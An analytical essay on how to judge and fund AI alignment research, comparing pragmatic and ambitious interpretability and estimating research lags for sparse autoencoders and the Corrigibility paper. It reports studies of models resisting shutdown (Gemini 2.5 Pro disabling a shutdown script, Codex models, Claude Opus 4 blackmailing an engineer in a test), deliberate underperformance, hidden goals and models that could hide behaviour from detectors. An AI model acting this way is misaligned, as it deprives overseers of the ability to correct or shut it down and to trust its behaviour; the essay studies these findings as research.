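| Basic research | Legible | Oriented to safety | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much of interpretability | Yes | Yes | Little help, since ideas already pass freely |
| Agent foundations | No | Yes | Translation into terms that applied researchers use |
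| Some physics and neuroscience | No | No | People who introduce its specialists to AI safety |

This explains why engineers have paid far more attention to the theory of superposition than to agent foundations. The basic-applied split does not explain the difference, because both are basic research by the group's definition.

How useful research looks is a poor guide to how useful it will be, though. Sparse autoencoders had an obvious purpose, but a simple probe was better at detecting harmful requests. Computational mechanics, a theory from physics, seemed unrelated to AI safety until outsiders showed its relevance to interpretability.

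A future safety case is also a much vaguer aim than fixing Bigo's vats. The group left the details of its safety cases to later work, and a researcher can claim that almost any finding would help with an argument nobody has written yet.

### A distant goal and a task for today

Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to solve this problem by requiring a test on existing models. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), the team announced that it had moved from ambitious interpretability, which aims to reverse-engineer networks almost completely, to pragmatic interpretability, which aims to solve specific safety problems with whatever method works. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, given the day after publication, Nanda presented the change as his team's attempt to have more impact.

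Under the new approach, researchers start with a goal that would help make artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe. The goal concerns future systems, so they usually can't study it directly. Instead they choose a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that stands in for the goal. If the goal is to stop future models from behaving differently when tested, the proxy task might be to suppress a current model's recognition of tests, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Nanda's team suggests asking whether success on the task would make the researchers believe they were closer to the goal, and choosing a different task if it wouldn't.

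The team blamed its slow progress on the lack of practical tasks for testing its methods. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and measured success mainly by how accurately they reconstructed a model's activity with few features. Perfect accuracy would have been very valuable but was very unlikely, and nobody knew how much a smaller error mattered. The team felt that in the six months after *Towards Monosemanticity* it had learned little about whether autoencoders could make any given activity understandable. It learned much more once it compared them with other methods on practical tasks.

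A proxy task can also test understanding. One of the team's examples was the auditing game, in which groups of researchers looked for a model's hidden goal. Researchers can also test an explanation by checking a prediction based on it. For example, if a single direction in a model's activity controls whether it refuses harmful requests, removing that direction should make the model comply with them.

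Researchers may solve the proxy task without getting closer to the goal. Nanda's team imagined a lie detector that catches a model only when the model writes "I should lie now". It would do very well on a test full of such admissions but fail against a model that lies strategically. The team advises researchers to keep looking for ways they could succeed at the task without making progress toward the goal.

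The team calls interpretability work applied when a real task, such as detecting misuse, is the goal itself, whereas a proxy task only measures progress towards something else. Two teams could therefore build the same detector, one as applied research and the other to learn which methods are likely to work on future models. As with the two chemists who run the same reaction, a statistician would have to ask each team its purpose to classify the work.

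### The model that avoided shutdown

Researchers in the programme try the simplest methods first, including ones that don't involve looking inside the model. The team's main example was a study of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model that sometimes prevented its own shutdown.

The model was solving a series of maths problems on a computer. The researchers told it that asking for the next problem would lead to a shutdown before it had finished them all. The script that would carry out the shutdown was on the same computer, and the model could disable it. The model sometimes did so, even when the instructions explicitly asked it to allow the shutdown.

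This looks like the problem that Soares and colleagues studied in 2015, in which an agent avoids shutdown because it can achieve more by continuing. Nanda's team wanted to know whether the model was misaligned or its behaviour had a harmless explanation. Studying the internals of such a large model takes substantial resources, so the researchers first read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. The model seemed confused by two conflicting instructions, and it sometimes prioritised the maths. When the researchers added that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied. They stopped there because the simple method had worked.

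Changing the instructions gave better evidence than the chain of thought alone, because it tested a prediction. But it showed only that a clear instruction was enough for this model in this setting. The organisation Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex programming models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction. Nanda's team could not examine those models, but guessed that they might treat the script as a coding puzzle.

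Zvi Mowshowitz raised a different objection in his newsletter *AI #145*. He thought the question of whether a model is scheming or just confused was itself confused, because the boundary between the two is much less solid than it appears. A reply conceded that the question is complicated, but held that some bad outcomes come from a system pursuing a goal and others don't, and that people need to be able to tell them apart. The experiment avoids part of this dispute, because a developer can use the clearer instruction without settling what to call the model's earlier behaviour. But the developer will need a better account of that behaviour to predict what the next model will do.

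### Two weeks to find something

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* allows researchers to follow their curiosity without a proxy task if they start in a setting that resembles future systems in important ways. They should also set a time limit in advance and, when it ends, look for a task that would confirm what they have found. The team aims for two weeks, though it accepts that slower research needs longer. If the researchers can't find a task, they should usually stop, or extend the limit only once.

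One project began by comparing a model trained to reason with the original model it was made from. The two mostly predicted the same words, but they differed sharply at the start of some sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model went back to check its work. The original model could do this too if someone supplied the "Wait". The researchers guessed that training had mainly taught the model when to go back. They then built a hybrid in which the original model wrote the text and the reasoning model only signalled when to reconsider. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

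Other successes fit the time limit less well. Nanda's team's first example of pragmatic research was the work on Sonnet 4.5 by Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic. Nanda's team wrote that this work began when someone wondered what would happen if they made the model think it was in real use. Researchers supervised by Lindsey also spent a month or two on the question "What is the Assistant?" before they found a direction in the model's activity that seemed to represent its usual character. Only after that did they think of practical tests, such as whether strengthening the direction made the model harder to trick. Nanda's team thought the project might have led nowhere if it had started with such tests.

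Nanda's team attributed these exceptions to Lindsey's unusually good judgement and his group's early access to new models, where interesting discoveries are easier to make. This explanation may be right, but it makes the two-week rule hard to test, because any successful project that breaks it can be credited to exceptional people.

The two-week limit covers the time to a promising sign, so it is also not a research lag. The team hopes for a practical payoff within about ten years, and especially values work that pays off in two to five years because it thinks AGI could arrive that soon. Even if AGI were 20 years away, the team would still want frequent tests, because it thinks long-term progress usually breaks down into shorter steps.

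### What a time limit does to breakthroughs

One objection is that undirected basic science produces rare but very large breakthroughs, which a two-week limit would prevent. Nanda's team replied that this might be true. Its members disagreed about how much such work the field needs but agreed that some people should do it. They argued that too many already do, because researchers find it appealing, so a researcher now deciding what to work on should probably choose pragmatic work. They also thought it harder to identify a great idea than to persevere with one.

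An invented example shows what this depends on. Suppose one idea in 100 leads to a breakthrough, and developing any idea takes a year. A team with two years can pick two ideas and develop both, which gives it about a 2% chance of a breakthrough. It can also spend the first year trying 26 ideas for two weeks each, and the second year developing one that showed promise. If great ideas always show promise within two weeks and poor ideas never do, its chance is

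1 − 0.99²⁶ ≈ 23%

If great ideas show promise that early only 5% of the time, and the team drops everything else, its chance is

1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.05)²⁶ ≈ 1.3%

which is worse than picking two ideas blindly. The two strategies are about equal when 8% of great ideas show early promise. Promising ideas that turn out to be poor would raise that figure. In interpretability, where an experiment may take a day, the real figure could easily be higher than this. In agent foundations, where there may be nothing to run an experiment on, it could be close to zero.

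The team's argument about the next researcher also depends on how many people already do each kind of work. They believed most of the field favoured curiosity-driven science, but found it hard to tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering in particular was overcrowded.

### Ngo and Shah

In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Richard Ngo argued that asking how research will have an impact, and whether it will do so within ten years, steers people away from important science. He thought it nearly impossible to say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will change the world, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to do so before they had invented their theories.

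A commenter on an earlier post, *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, had already made this argument, using Galileo and the discovery of electricity as examples. Another commenter replied that someone in charge of producing superconductors can sensibly prefer one kind of explanation to another, and that praising undirected research doesn't answer that person. People can value undirected research and still judge one line of it unpromising.

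Ngo also complained that much of AI safety had become "marginalist", meaning that people were no longer even trying to solve alignment. His examples included safety cases, which the group on LessWrong had proposed as an inspiration for basic research. He considered pragmatic interpretability more principled than these examples, but still a step toward marginalism.

Rohin Shah, who leads Google DeepMind's AGI safety and alignment team, replied that the vast majority of the world's progress comes from marginalist approaches, so people who think such approaches can succeed should generally prefer them. Later in the discussion, Ngo regretted the word "marginalist" because it had combined his complaint that some people were aiming mainly at political results with his complaint that others were using engineering methods where he wanted scientific ones. Shah stood by his claim with "engineering"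 in place of "marginalist", but pointed out that Ngo's "engineering" included a lot that most people call science.

By the end, Ngo and Shah disagreed mostly about risk. Ngo thought engineering could reduce the danger only with luck, and could also do harm. He said agent foundations and interpretability were roughly the only parts of AI safety that seemed robustly good to him. Shah accepted that any approach could backfire, but expected engineering to reduce the risk substantially overall.

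Both sides had weak evidence for their general claims about progress. Newton and Darwin would probably have failed a two-week test, but so would many people whose long projects came to nothing. Shah may well be right that small improvements make up most progress, but rare breakthroughs could still be worth more.

Another commenter asked whether curiosity had caused the problem, since it drove much of the progress in AI. Ngo answered that early AI researchers had wanted to understand cognition, and that the field put this aside when it turned to deep learning and to results that are easier to measure. On this view, AI became dangerous because people stopped asking why it worked. He admitted that such an explanation is easy to fit to events afterwards.

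### Ambitious research with its own measurements

A member of OpenAI's interpretability team replied to the pragmatists within days with *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which gave two reasons for seeking a full understanding of how networks work. This understanding would help researchers distinguish between explanations that predict the same outward behaviour, for example by showing whether a well-behaved model is scheming. It would also be more likely to apply to future systems, because people who know why a safety method works can better predict when it will stop working.

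They agreed with Nanda's team that a field needs frequent feedback, but thought ambitious research already had it. Researchers can propose a circuit, replace the activity of everything outside it with average values, and check whether the network still does its task. A 2022 study explained one simple behaviour with more than two dozen attention heads, which are components that move information between words. With 64 channels each, the heads had over 1,500 in all. OpenAI's newer circuits explained behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

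The comparison makes the newer method look better than it is, because OpenAI trained new, sparser networks that were easier to interpret, whereas the 2022 study examined an existing network. The writer acknowledged this and guessed that researchers could extend the method to existing models. They also acknowledged that every current technique scores zero on the strictest measures, so researchers have to use weaker ones. Their next target was an interpretable version of GPT-1, a very early language model.

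Nanda's team wants to judge ambitious work by what it achieves on practical tasks, and would not accept a smaller circuit as sufficient evidence of progress. It holds projects on tiny language models to a higher standard because the models' quirks may not carry over to large ones. The OpenAI researcher was willing to study small models for a long time, on the theory that people would learn from an interpretable GPT-1 how to make an interpretable GPT-2.

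A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* doubted that anyone could fully understand AI systems, because they absorb much of the world's detail and no person can hold all of it. Even a complete answer to one question would require checking that nothing hidden elsewhere in the network changes it. The commenter saw little reason to distinguish ambitious researchers from pragmatic ones if the ambitious ones settle for much more reliable answers instead of complete ones.

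Another commenter thought that pragmatic methods would eventually stop helping. If developers repeatedly adjust a model until a detector no longer flags it, they may produce one that hides its bad behaviour from the detector. A deeper understanding might let them correct the cause. By "promising", the commenter meant work that could lead somewhere with ten years of effort and perhaps a lot of help from AI systems. The earlier post *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* had also treated such help as a reason for uncertainty, since many AI systems doing research together could inspect every feature of an autoencoder in detail.

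The main reason to pursue ambitious work despite its low chance of success is the potential reward. The forum post *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* suggested that such work might one day guarantee that a model honestly reports its beliefs, and asked what pragmatic work could offer of comparable importance. Shah would presumably answer that several partial safeguards can together prevent a catastrophe, even if nobody can prove in advance that they will.

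### When the score becomes the aim

Requiring a measurable result can also change what researchers try to learn. In May 2026, Yogesh argued in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* that pragmatic interpretability combines two standards, understanding a model and beating other methods on a safety task, and that the second tends to replace the first. Studying a model's internals takes extra work, but the results are compared with those of simpler methods that don't require it. The research that wins this comparison survives, though it may not explain the most.

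*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) similarly warns that undisciplined pragmatists can claim success on easy proxies while avoiding the harder question of whether their results generalise.

Google DeepMind's comparison of probes supports part of Yogesh's argument. The team used the scores to help decide where to spend its time, but the scores didn't explain why the autoencoder features had done worse. A researcher who wanted to understand the model would have to run further experiments to find out, but could ignore the question if only the score mattered.

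But researchers can choose tasks that do test an explanation, as with the refusal direction. They settle for a good score in place of understanding only if they choose to, though a deadline or a reviewer who wants a better number makes that more likely.

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts defended theory more directly. He compared AI researchers who say they don't need theories to epidemiologists who say they don't need genetics. He accepted that doubting a new, untested theory can be reasonable, but thought doubting theories in general was a bad long-term bet, because deep causal theories "always lead to transformative new hypotheses, techniques, and products".

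"Always" is hard to test without a time limit, because a theory that has produced nothing so far may still do so. It also doesn't help funders, who have to choose between theories. Potts wanted researchers to analyse problems that really matter rather than only toy problems, and Nanda's team listed him among those who had made its points earlier, so he is hard to cite in defence of theory against pragmatism.

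Some of the benefits of ambitious work may go to other scientists first. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) credits interpretability researchers with finding concrete phenomena that learning theorists then try to explain from first principles. This contribution would not show up in results on a safety task.

### The position papers of 2026

Several papers in 2026 tried to turn these arguments into advice for the whole field. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues responded to the concern that much interpretability research has had no practical impact. They argued that the field needs the right criteria for judging its work more than it needs new methods. Their criterion is actionability, the extent to which a finding enables concrete decisions or interventions outside interpretability research. They identified five areas where interpretability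 could be especially useful, and wrote that they did not want to downplay exploratory research.

Their criterion would exclude the search for a smaller circuit as an end in itself, but include a finding that led a developer to delay a release. It is broader than a proxy task because a finding can affect a decision without improving a score. It also has no deadline, so a researcher could defend a long project by explaining which decision it might eventually affect.

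*Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* makes almost the same complaint, that people often generate explanations of a model's behaviour and then discard them without acting on them. It draws on an analysis of recent conference papers and a survey of practitioners. The "foundations" it calls for include clearer problems, better-specified evaluation and ways to feed explanations back into a system. Although its recommendation sounds like the opposite of Orgad and colleagues', both would have researchers decide what an explanation is for before they produce it.

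*Interpretability Should Prioritise Use-Inspired Basic Research for AI Safety*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, applies Stokes's ideas to the dispute. It compares the argument between ambitious and pragmatic researchers to the older one about basic and applied science, and recommends that both groups move towards use-inspired basic research. Researchers would choose practical problems but try to understand the relevant phenomena deeply. Ideally, they would find solutions that generalise and know where those solutions should and should not work.

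Knowing where a solution will fail would be useful. A developer who knows only the score of Google DeepMind's probe for harmful requests can't tell which future requests it will fail on. By working out what the probe detects, the developer could predict some of these requests, write them and check whether the probe fails.

The paper also presents the change as a way for both groups to innovate faster. Stokes's histories of successful research can't establish that, and classifying more recent successes, such as the work on Sonnet 4.5, wouldn't settle it either. Nanda's team classed that work as using a model's internals for control rather than understanding, which would put it in Edison's quadrant, but it began with curiosity about what the model would do.

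### What Stokes's category settles

Nearly everyone in the dispute could claim to do what Stokes called use-inspired basic research. The OpenAI researcher wants to understand networks so that alignment methods will keep working. Nanda's team wants methods that will work on future models, and often tries to explain the behaviour it studies. Even Ngo, who defends open-ended curiosity, wants it to help solve alignment. Stokes's category therefore does little to distinguish the two sides by their motives.

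Stokes's view gives some guidance about what to do once a simple method works. Nanda's team stopped investigating the shutdown script when a clearer instruction solved the problem. Researchers who followed Stokes would have a reason to continue, because they would also want to know why the model had prioritised the maths and whether other models would do the same. The results from the Codex models suggest this would have been worth finding out, though the team might reasonably have thought other problems were more urgent.

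Placing a project in Pasteur's quadrant does not help researchers decide how long to continue when nothing has worked yet, because a project can belong there in its tenth year as much as in its second week. Nanda's team wants a sign of progress soon and practical results within about a decade, while the OpenAI researcher will accept better explanations of small models for now, without setting a date for practical use. Barez and colleagues describe the division of resources between these approaches as an open challenge that does not appear to be technical. More experiments could still help, for instance by showing how often explanations of small models carry over to large ones.

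Agent foundations is the harder case, because its researchers often have no system on which to test their ideas. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* advises that when the best proxy tasks are extremely limited, people should usually wait until AI systems have advanced enough to provide better ones. Vladimir_Nesov advised starting such work early so that AI systems could finish it. A commenter on the pragmatic programme suggested, as a compromise, that researchers could continue without a proxy task if they can explain why one should be hard to find and why the work is still worth doing. The commenter called this a much higher bar, since other people would have to judge the explanation without an experiment.

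## What happens when a research lag is calculated for alignment work

A funder may want a figure for how long ambitious and pragmatic research each take to become useful. An average lag can provide one only if each piece of research has a single type, a start date and a date of first use, and if the research influenced that use. The conditions that are hard to meet differ between agent foundations and interpretability.

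### Which projects to count

The average lag for alignment research depends on which projects belong to the field, and researchers disagree about that. *Defining alignment research* (Ngo, 2024) examines the common practice of sorting research by its effects, which counts work as alignment research if it can make AI systems more aligned and as capabilities research if it can make them more capable. But much work does both. Training on human feedback makes language models more obedient and also better at carrying out tasks. Interpretability helps people inspect a model and can also help them get more capable behaviour out of it. Researchers also disagree about which effects are good, and most machine learning research is neither kind, because it only improves performance in some narrow area.

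One commenter preferred to count research as alignment research if the researcher's main motive is to find out how to make AI systems aligned. The commenter argued that motives are easier to judge than effects because people usually state them. Ngo replied that readers would then have to look into an unfamiliar author's social life before they could classify a paper. He gave Chris Olah, who started the circuits programme, as a hard case. Ngo had talked to Olah and was confident that Olah cared about alignment, but couldn't tell whether this made up 10% or 90% of his motivation, and doubted that anyone could meaningfully measure it.

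In *Defining alignment research*, Ngo's own proposal was to classify projects by whether they study a model's internal cognition or only its behaviour, and whether they concern average or worst-case performance. He put agent foundations at the cognition and worst-case ends of these scales. He put mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the algorithms inside a network, next to it, a step closer to the average case. Ngo admitted that the exact placement is subjective. His scheme also classes both agendas as the same kind of science, so it gives a funder no reason to expect different lags.

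A reviewer of the post suggested replacing the distinction between average and worst cases with one between fragile methods, which people can repair after each failure, and robust methods, which they need when even one failure would be unacceptable. This distinction matters for lags because engineers can start using a fragile method early and improve it as they go, while a robust method may have no use until it is nearly finished. The robust method's lag should therefore be longer, even if researchers make equally fast progress on both.

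These disagreements would change the average lag. Ngo thought Olah had done more than almost anyone else to benefit alignment, while another commenter considered Olah's work nearly irrelevant to it. If the second commenter is right, a funder should leave out sparse autoencoders, which account for most of the completed lags.

### Two papers under three definitions

The distinction between basic and applied research causes similar problems even for single papers, such as "Toy Models of Superposition", by Elhage and colleagues, and "Corrigibility", by Soares and colleagues.

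Under the OECD's definitions, the work on toy networks is basic research, because Elhage and colleagues wanted to know how networks store features and had a very general practical hope of making claims about the safety of AI systems. *Corrigibility* counts as applied research because its aim was specific, but as basic research if judged by how soon people could apply it.

Project Hindsight counted studies of natural phenomena as science. A neural network trained on artificial data is hardly a natural phenomenon, so a strict Hindsight team might have classed the toy networks as equipment and the work on them as technology, though most people would probably call that work science.

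Hindsight also classified research by the steps it followed. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering described undirected research as moving from an observation to a hypothesis, an experiment and a report to other scientists. Elhage and colleagues followed almost exactly these steps, starting from the observation that some neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Corrigibility* is closer to directed research because it starts from a stated problem, though the researchers had posed the problem themselves and tested their solutions by proof instead of experiment.

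Stokes would probably have put both papers in Pasteur's quadrant.

| Definition | "Toy Models of Superposition" | *Corrigibility* |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, by aim | Basic | Applied |
| OECD, by how soon people could apply it | Basic | Basic |
| Project Hindsight | Undirected science | Directed science |
| Stokes | Use-inspired basic research | Use-inspired basic research |

In two of the four rows, the agent foundations paper is the more applied one. A funder who relied on Hindsight would expect *Corrigibility* to become useful in about nine years and the work on toy networks to take perhaps 20 or more. But researchers were training sparse autoencoders on language models within about a year of the toy networks work, and no developer is known to have used utility indifference. Two papers can't refute a pattern found in weapons research, but they show that a lag taken from that research can be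 badly misleading when papers are classified as basic or applied by their stated aims.

### Sparse autoencoders: 2, 3 or 29 years

Sparse autoencoders are the best case for calculating a lag, because their origins and a use are both documented. The lag could start in 1996, when Olshausen and Field proposed sparse coding to explain how cells in the brain's visual cortex represent images. It could also start with the 2022 work on toy networks, or in 2023, when Cunningham and colleagues and then Bricken and colleagues published results from language models.

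The lag also has at least two possible end dates. One is March 2025, when Marks and colleagues published their auditing game. Another is September 2025, when Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 described the pre-release audit of that model's internals.

| Start | Lag to the auditing game, March 2025 | Lag to the audit of Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse coding in neuroscience, 1996 | 29 years | 29 years |
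| Superposition in toy networks, 2022 | 3 years | 3 years |
| Sparse autoencoders on language models, 2023 | 2 years | 2 years |

Each figure is one calendar year subtracted from another, so it can be wrong by almost a year. That error matters little for the first row but a great deal for the last, because a result from 2023 could have appeared between just over one year and just over two years before the auditing game.

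The choice of start date changes the lag by up to 27 years, compared with six months for the end date. The six figures average just over 11 years, though none lies between 3 and 29. Other start dates are also defensible. The lag is four years if counted from 2021, when a group applied sparse coding to a language model. Barez and colleagues mention Geoffrey Hinton's 1986 demonstration that networks can learn to spread a concept over many units. If an analyst treats this as the origin of superposition, the lag is 39 years.

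The 29-year figure overstates how long sparse coding took to become useful. Engineers had used it for other purposes, such as processing images, long before anyone audited a language model. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, date only from 2017, so the systems people later examined did not exist for at least 21 of the 29 years. Faster research on sparse coding would not have shortened that wait.

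The two-year figure has the opposite problem, because it leaves out nearly everything the tool depended on. The same people and organisations also did much of both the early research and the later application. Anthropic employed the researchers who studied toy networks, those who scaled up the autoencoders and those who audited Sonnet 4.5, so it could use its own results without waiting for another organisation to hear about them, believe them and find staff to apply them.

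### What counts as a first use

A planner might also reject both end points, because researchers had trained the model in the auditing game to have the goal that the teams were looking for. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which tests tools for explaining language models, notes that it is unclear whether success with implanted behaviour carries over to behaviour that arises naturally. On that view, the game was an experiment on the tools, and their first use came later.

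It is also uncertain how much the autoencoders contributed. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which describes how Google DeepMind plans to make advanced AI safe, the successful teams relied heavily on samples of the training data. If searching the data would have been enough, the game was a first use of sparse autoencoders, but the teams didn't need them.

Analysts could also disagree about which pre-release audit first used interpretability. When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it listed "lightweight interpretability pilots" among its methods, but said the assessment left out most of the interpretability tools it expected to matter eventually. Four months later, it described its use of such tools on Sonnet 4.5 as a first. It evidently didn't count the pilots, though another analyst might.

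A stricter planner would require the audit to have changed a decision. Anthropic's summary of how it chose the safeguards for Sonnet 4.5 described automated tests of dangerous capabilities and comparisons with earlier models, but not the audit of the model's internals. The audit may have made people more confident about releasing the model, but there is no date on which it clearly changed what they did.

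Other people also may not adopt a tool after its first use. In December 2025, nine months after the first auditing game, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* reported a contest in which a team had the similar task of finding out which models were deliberately underperforming. The team decided against using sparse autoencoders because training one for each model would have taken significant time and effort. The researchers later tried some ready-made ones, when they already knew the answers, and remained largely divided over whether they would have helped.

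Research and use also influenced each other. Anthropic suggested repeating its experiments on Sonnet 4.5 as its tests improve, so that what researchers find inside a model helps them write better tests. Those tests will then give interpretability researchers new behaviour to explain. Subtracting 2022 from 2025 still gives a lag, but it covers only one part of this cycle.

### From *Corrigibility* to models that resist replacement

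Agent foundations also has an obvious candidate for a lag, the ten years between 2015, when Soares and colleagues published *Corrigibility*, and 2025, when several groups found language models that resisted shutdown.

One of these experiments was Google DeepMind's study of Gemini 2.5 Pro. In another, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4 act as an assistant at a fictional company, where it read emails implying that it would soon be taken offline and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair, and did so in 84% of attempts even when the emails said that its replacement shared its values and was more capable. Anthropic had designed the scenario so that the model's only options were blackmail or accepting its replacement. When it had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge.

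| Possible end | Lag from 2015 | Did it draw on *Corrigibility*? |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmail test of Claude Opus 4, 2025 | 10 years | Not established |
| Shutdown study of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | 10 years | Not established |
| A developer uses utility indifference | No known date | It would have to |

The ten-year gap is easy to calculate but may not be a research lag. The experimenters could have taken the idea from the paper or from the many discussions that followed it. They could also have thought of it themselves, since people can wonder whether a machine would resist being switched off without having read a theorem about it. Anthropic's description of the blackmail test cites no earlier theory, but this is only weak evidence against a link, because people seldom cite ideas that everyone in their field already knows. Somebody would have to settle the question by asking the experimenters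 where they got the idea, as the Hindsight teams asked engineers.

Even if a link were proven, the experiments would not be a use of the paper's method. At most, they confirmed a concern raised in the paper, in systems very different from the agents it describes. The Gemini researchers solved their problem with a clearer instruction, which required no correction to a utility function. A planner can record a lag of ten years if a confirmed concern counts as a use, but has to leave the entry blank if a use requires a safer system.

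Start dates in agent foundations are uncertain for a different reason. According to *Defining alignment research*, MIRI kept some of its agent foundations research secret because it thought the work might make AI systems more capable. If researchers withhold a result, a lag measured from its discovery includes years when nobody else could have used it.

Some of the delay may also have been deliberate. The reviewer who proposed the distinction between robust and fragile methods compared AI to a dangerous machine whose dangerous parts should go in last. By the same reasoning, theorists were right to start with parts of the theory of agents that nobody could immediately use to build one. The reviewer thought this was still partly true, but that alignment had become so urgent that researchers might have to make their theories applicable quite soon. If theorists once avoided applications on purpose,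 their past lags are a poor guide to how long similar work would take now.

### Unfinished work

The sample is only two cases, one family of tools and one paper, and hindsight affected the choice of both. Sparse autoencoders attract attention because developers used them. Nobody calculates a lag for the interpretability methods that people tried in 2020 and abandoned.

Work that people may still use one day causes a bigger problem. Suppose funders paid for ten projects in 2015, and that by 2025 people had used two of them, after three years and seven years. The average of the completed lags is five years. But the other eight have already waited ten years each, so even if people started using all of them tomorrow, the average would be

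(3 + 7 + 8 × 10) / 10 = 9 years

The true average will be higher, and if some projects never find a use, there isn't one.

This affects young fields most. By the end of 2025, research that began with the circuits programme in 2020 could not have a completed lag longer than five years, however slow the research was. Medicine's records go back much further, so its completed lags can be much longer. A funder who compares a three-year lag in interpretability with a 17-year lag in medicine is partly comparing the ages of the two fields.

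### What a planner can ask instead

A planner can give up on a single average and still say something useful about time. One option is to estimate a range, along with the chance that anyone will ever use the work. Suppose a funder is choosing between a new theory and an improvement to a detector, and estimates the following:

| | Chance of ever being useful | Share of that within 3 years | Share within 10 years |
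|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 60% | 10% | 50% |
| Detector | 20% | 70% | 90% |

The theory has a 0.6 × 0.1 = 6% chance of being useful within three years, and the detector has a 0.2 × 0.7 = 14% chance. The chances within ten years are 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% for the theory and 0.2 × 0.9 = 18% for the detector. The detector has the shorter typical lag but is the better choice only if the deadline is close. The funder has to guess all these numbers, but using a single average lag would hide the guesses.

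An applicant can also estimate a lag for a single project by naming a first use and listing what has to happen before it. For an autoencoder meant to help with audits, somebody has to train it, check that its features mean what they seem to, and find an auditor with time to use it. The team that looked for underperforming models stopped at the first of these steps. Anthropic saved some work on Sonnet 4.5 by training an autoencoder on one version of the model and checking that it also worked on others. These estimates are most believable when the remaining steps are familiar. *Corrigibility* could not have listed the steps to a first use, because it expected that the eventual solution would probably look nothing like its own.

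A planner can also ask directly about the things a lag is supposed to summarise. The most informative question is probably how soon the researchers would find out they were wrong. *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, is most optimistic about automating work that people can check by experiment, formal methods such as proof, or both. The rest is "conceptual alignment research", which the essay suggests the easier kinds might later help to automate.

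This question divides the two agendas differently than the basic-applied distinction does. Interpretability experiments and the proofs in *Logical Induction* are quick to check, but nobody has a quick way to check whether the five requirements in *Corrigibility* are the right ones.

Quick feedback can also be misleading. Human auditing games are slow to run, and *AuditBench* (2026) points out that they cannot be repeated with the same people once those people know the answer. *AuditBench* therefore offers a collection of models with various hidden behaviours for comparing many tools. This makes feedback faster, but the behaviours are still implanted, so a tool could get better at finding them without getting better at finding ones that arise naturally.

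The planner should also ask what access the researchers will have. The auditors of Sonnet 4.5 could compare the finished model with an earlier version because they worked for Anthropic, which trained it. An outside group would have needed Anthropic's permission to do the same. The same project could therefore take two years at one institution and never finish at another, and an average lag for the field would not show this difference.

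It also helps to know who will use the result. The autoencoders had a likely user in the same workplace. *Corrigibility* needed an engineer who was about to build a powerful agent with an explicit utility function, and no such engineer appeared. Nobody could have known this in 2015, but a funder could have asked what kind of system the work assumed and which parts would still apply if people built something else.

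### The case for keeping the split

A funder with several hundred proposals doesn't have time to ask all these questions about each one. The applicant's aim, though, is usually clear from the first page. A rough label based on that aim is useful if it beats guessing, and some evidence suggests it does. Project Hindsight and TRACES disagreed about almost everything else, but both found longer lags for research with no application in view. Neither study sorted its events by the OECD's test of how soon people could apply the results, so that test can't explain the finding.

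The labels can also help funders protect slow work. When proposals compete for the same money, those that promise results next year have an advantage, as both Bush and Bowman's committee warned. A funder can avoid this by setting aside a share for basic research, even without knowing its average lag. The share will still be roughly right if reviewers mislabel some borderline projects in each direction. A consistent mistake, such as labeling every paper about a named safety problem as applied, is more serious.

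People will probably keep using "basic" and "applied" anyway. Ngo thought "alignment research" and "capabilities research" were confused terms, but he expected people to keep using them, so he redefined them as opposite ends of a spectrum. Funders could do the same with "basic" and "applied" by sorting proposals by how soon anyone could use the results, whatever problem the applicant names. Judging by its first ten years, *Corrigibility* would go at the slow end.
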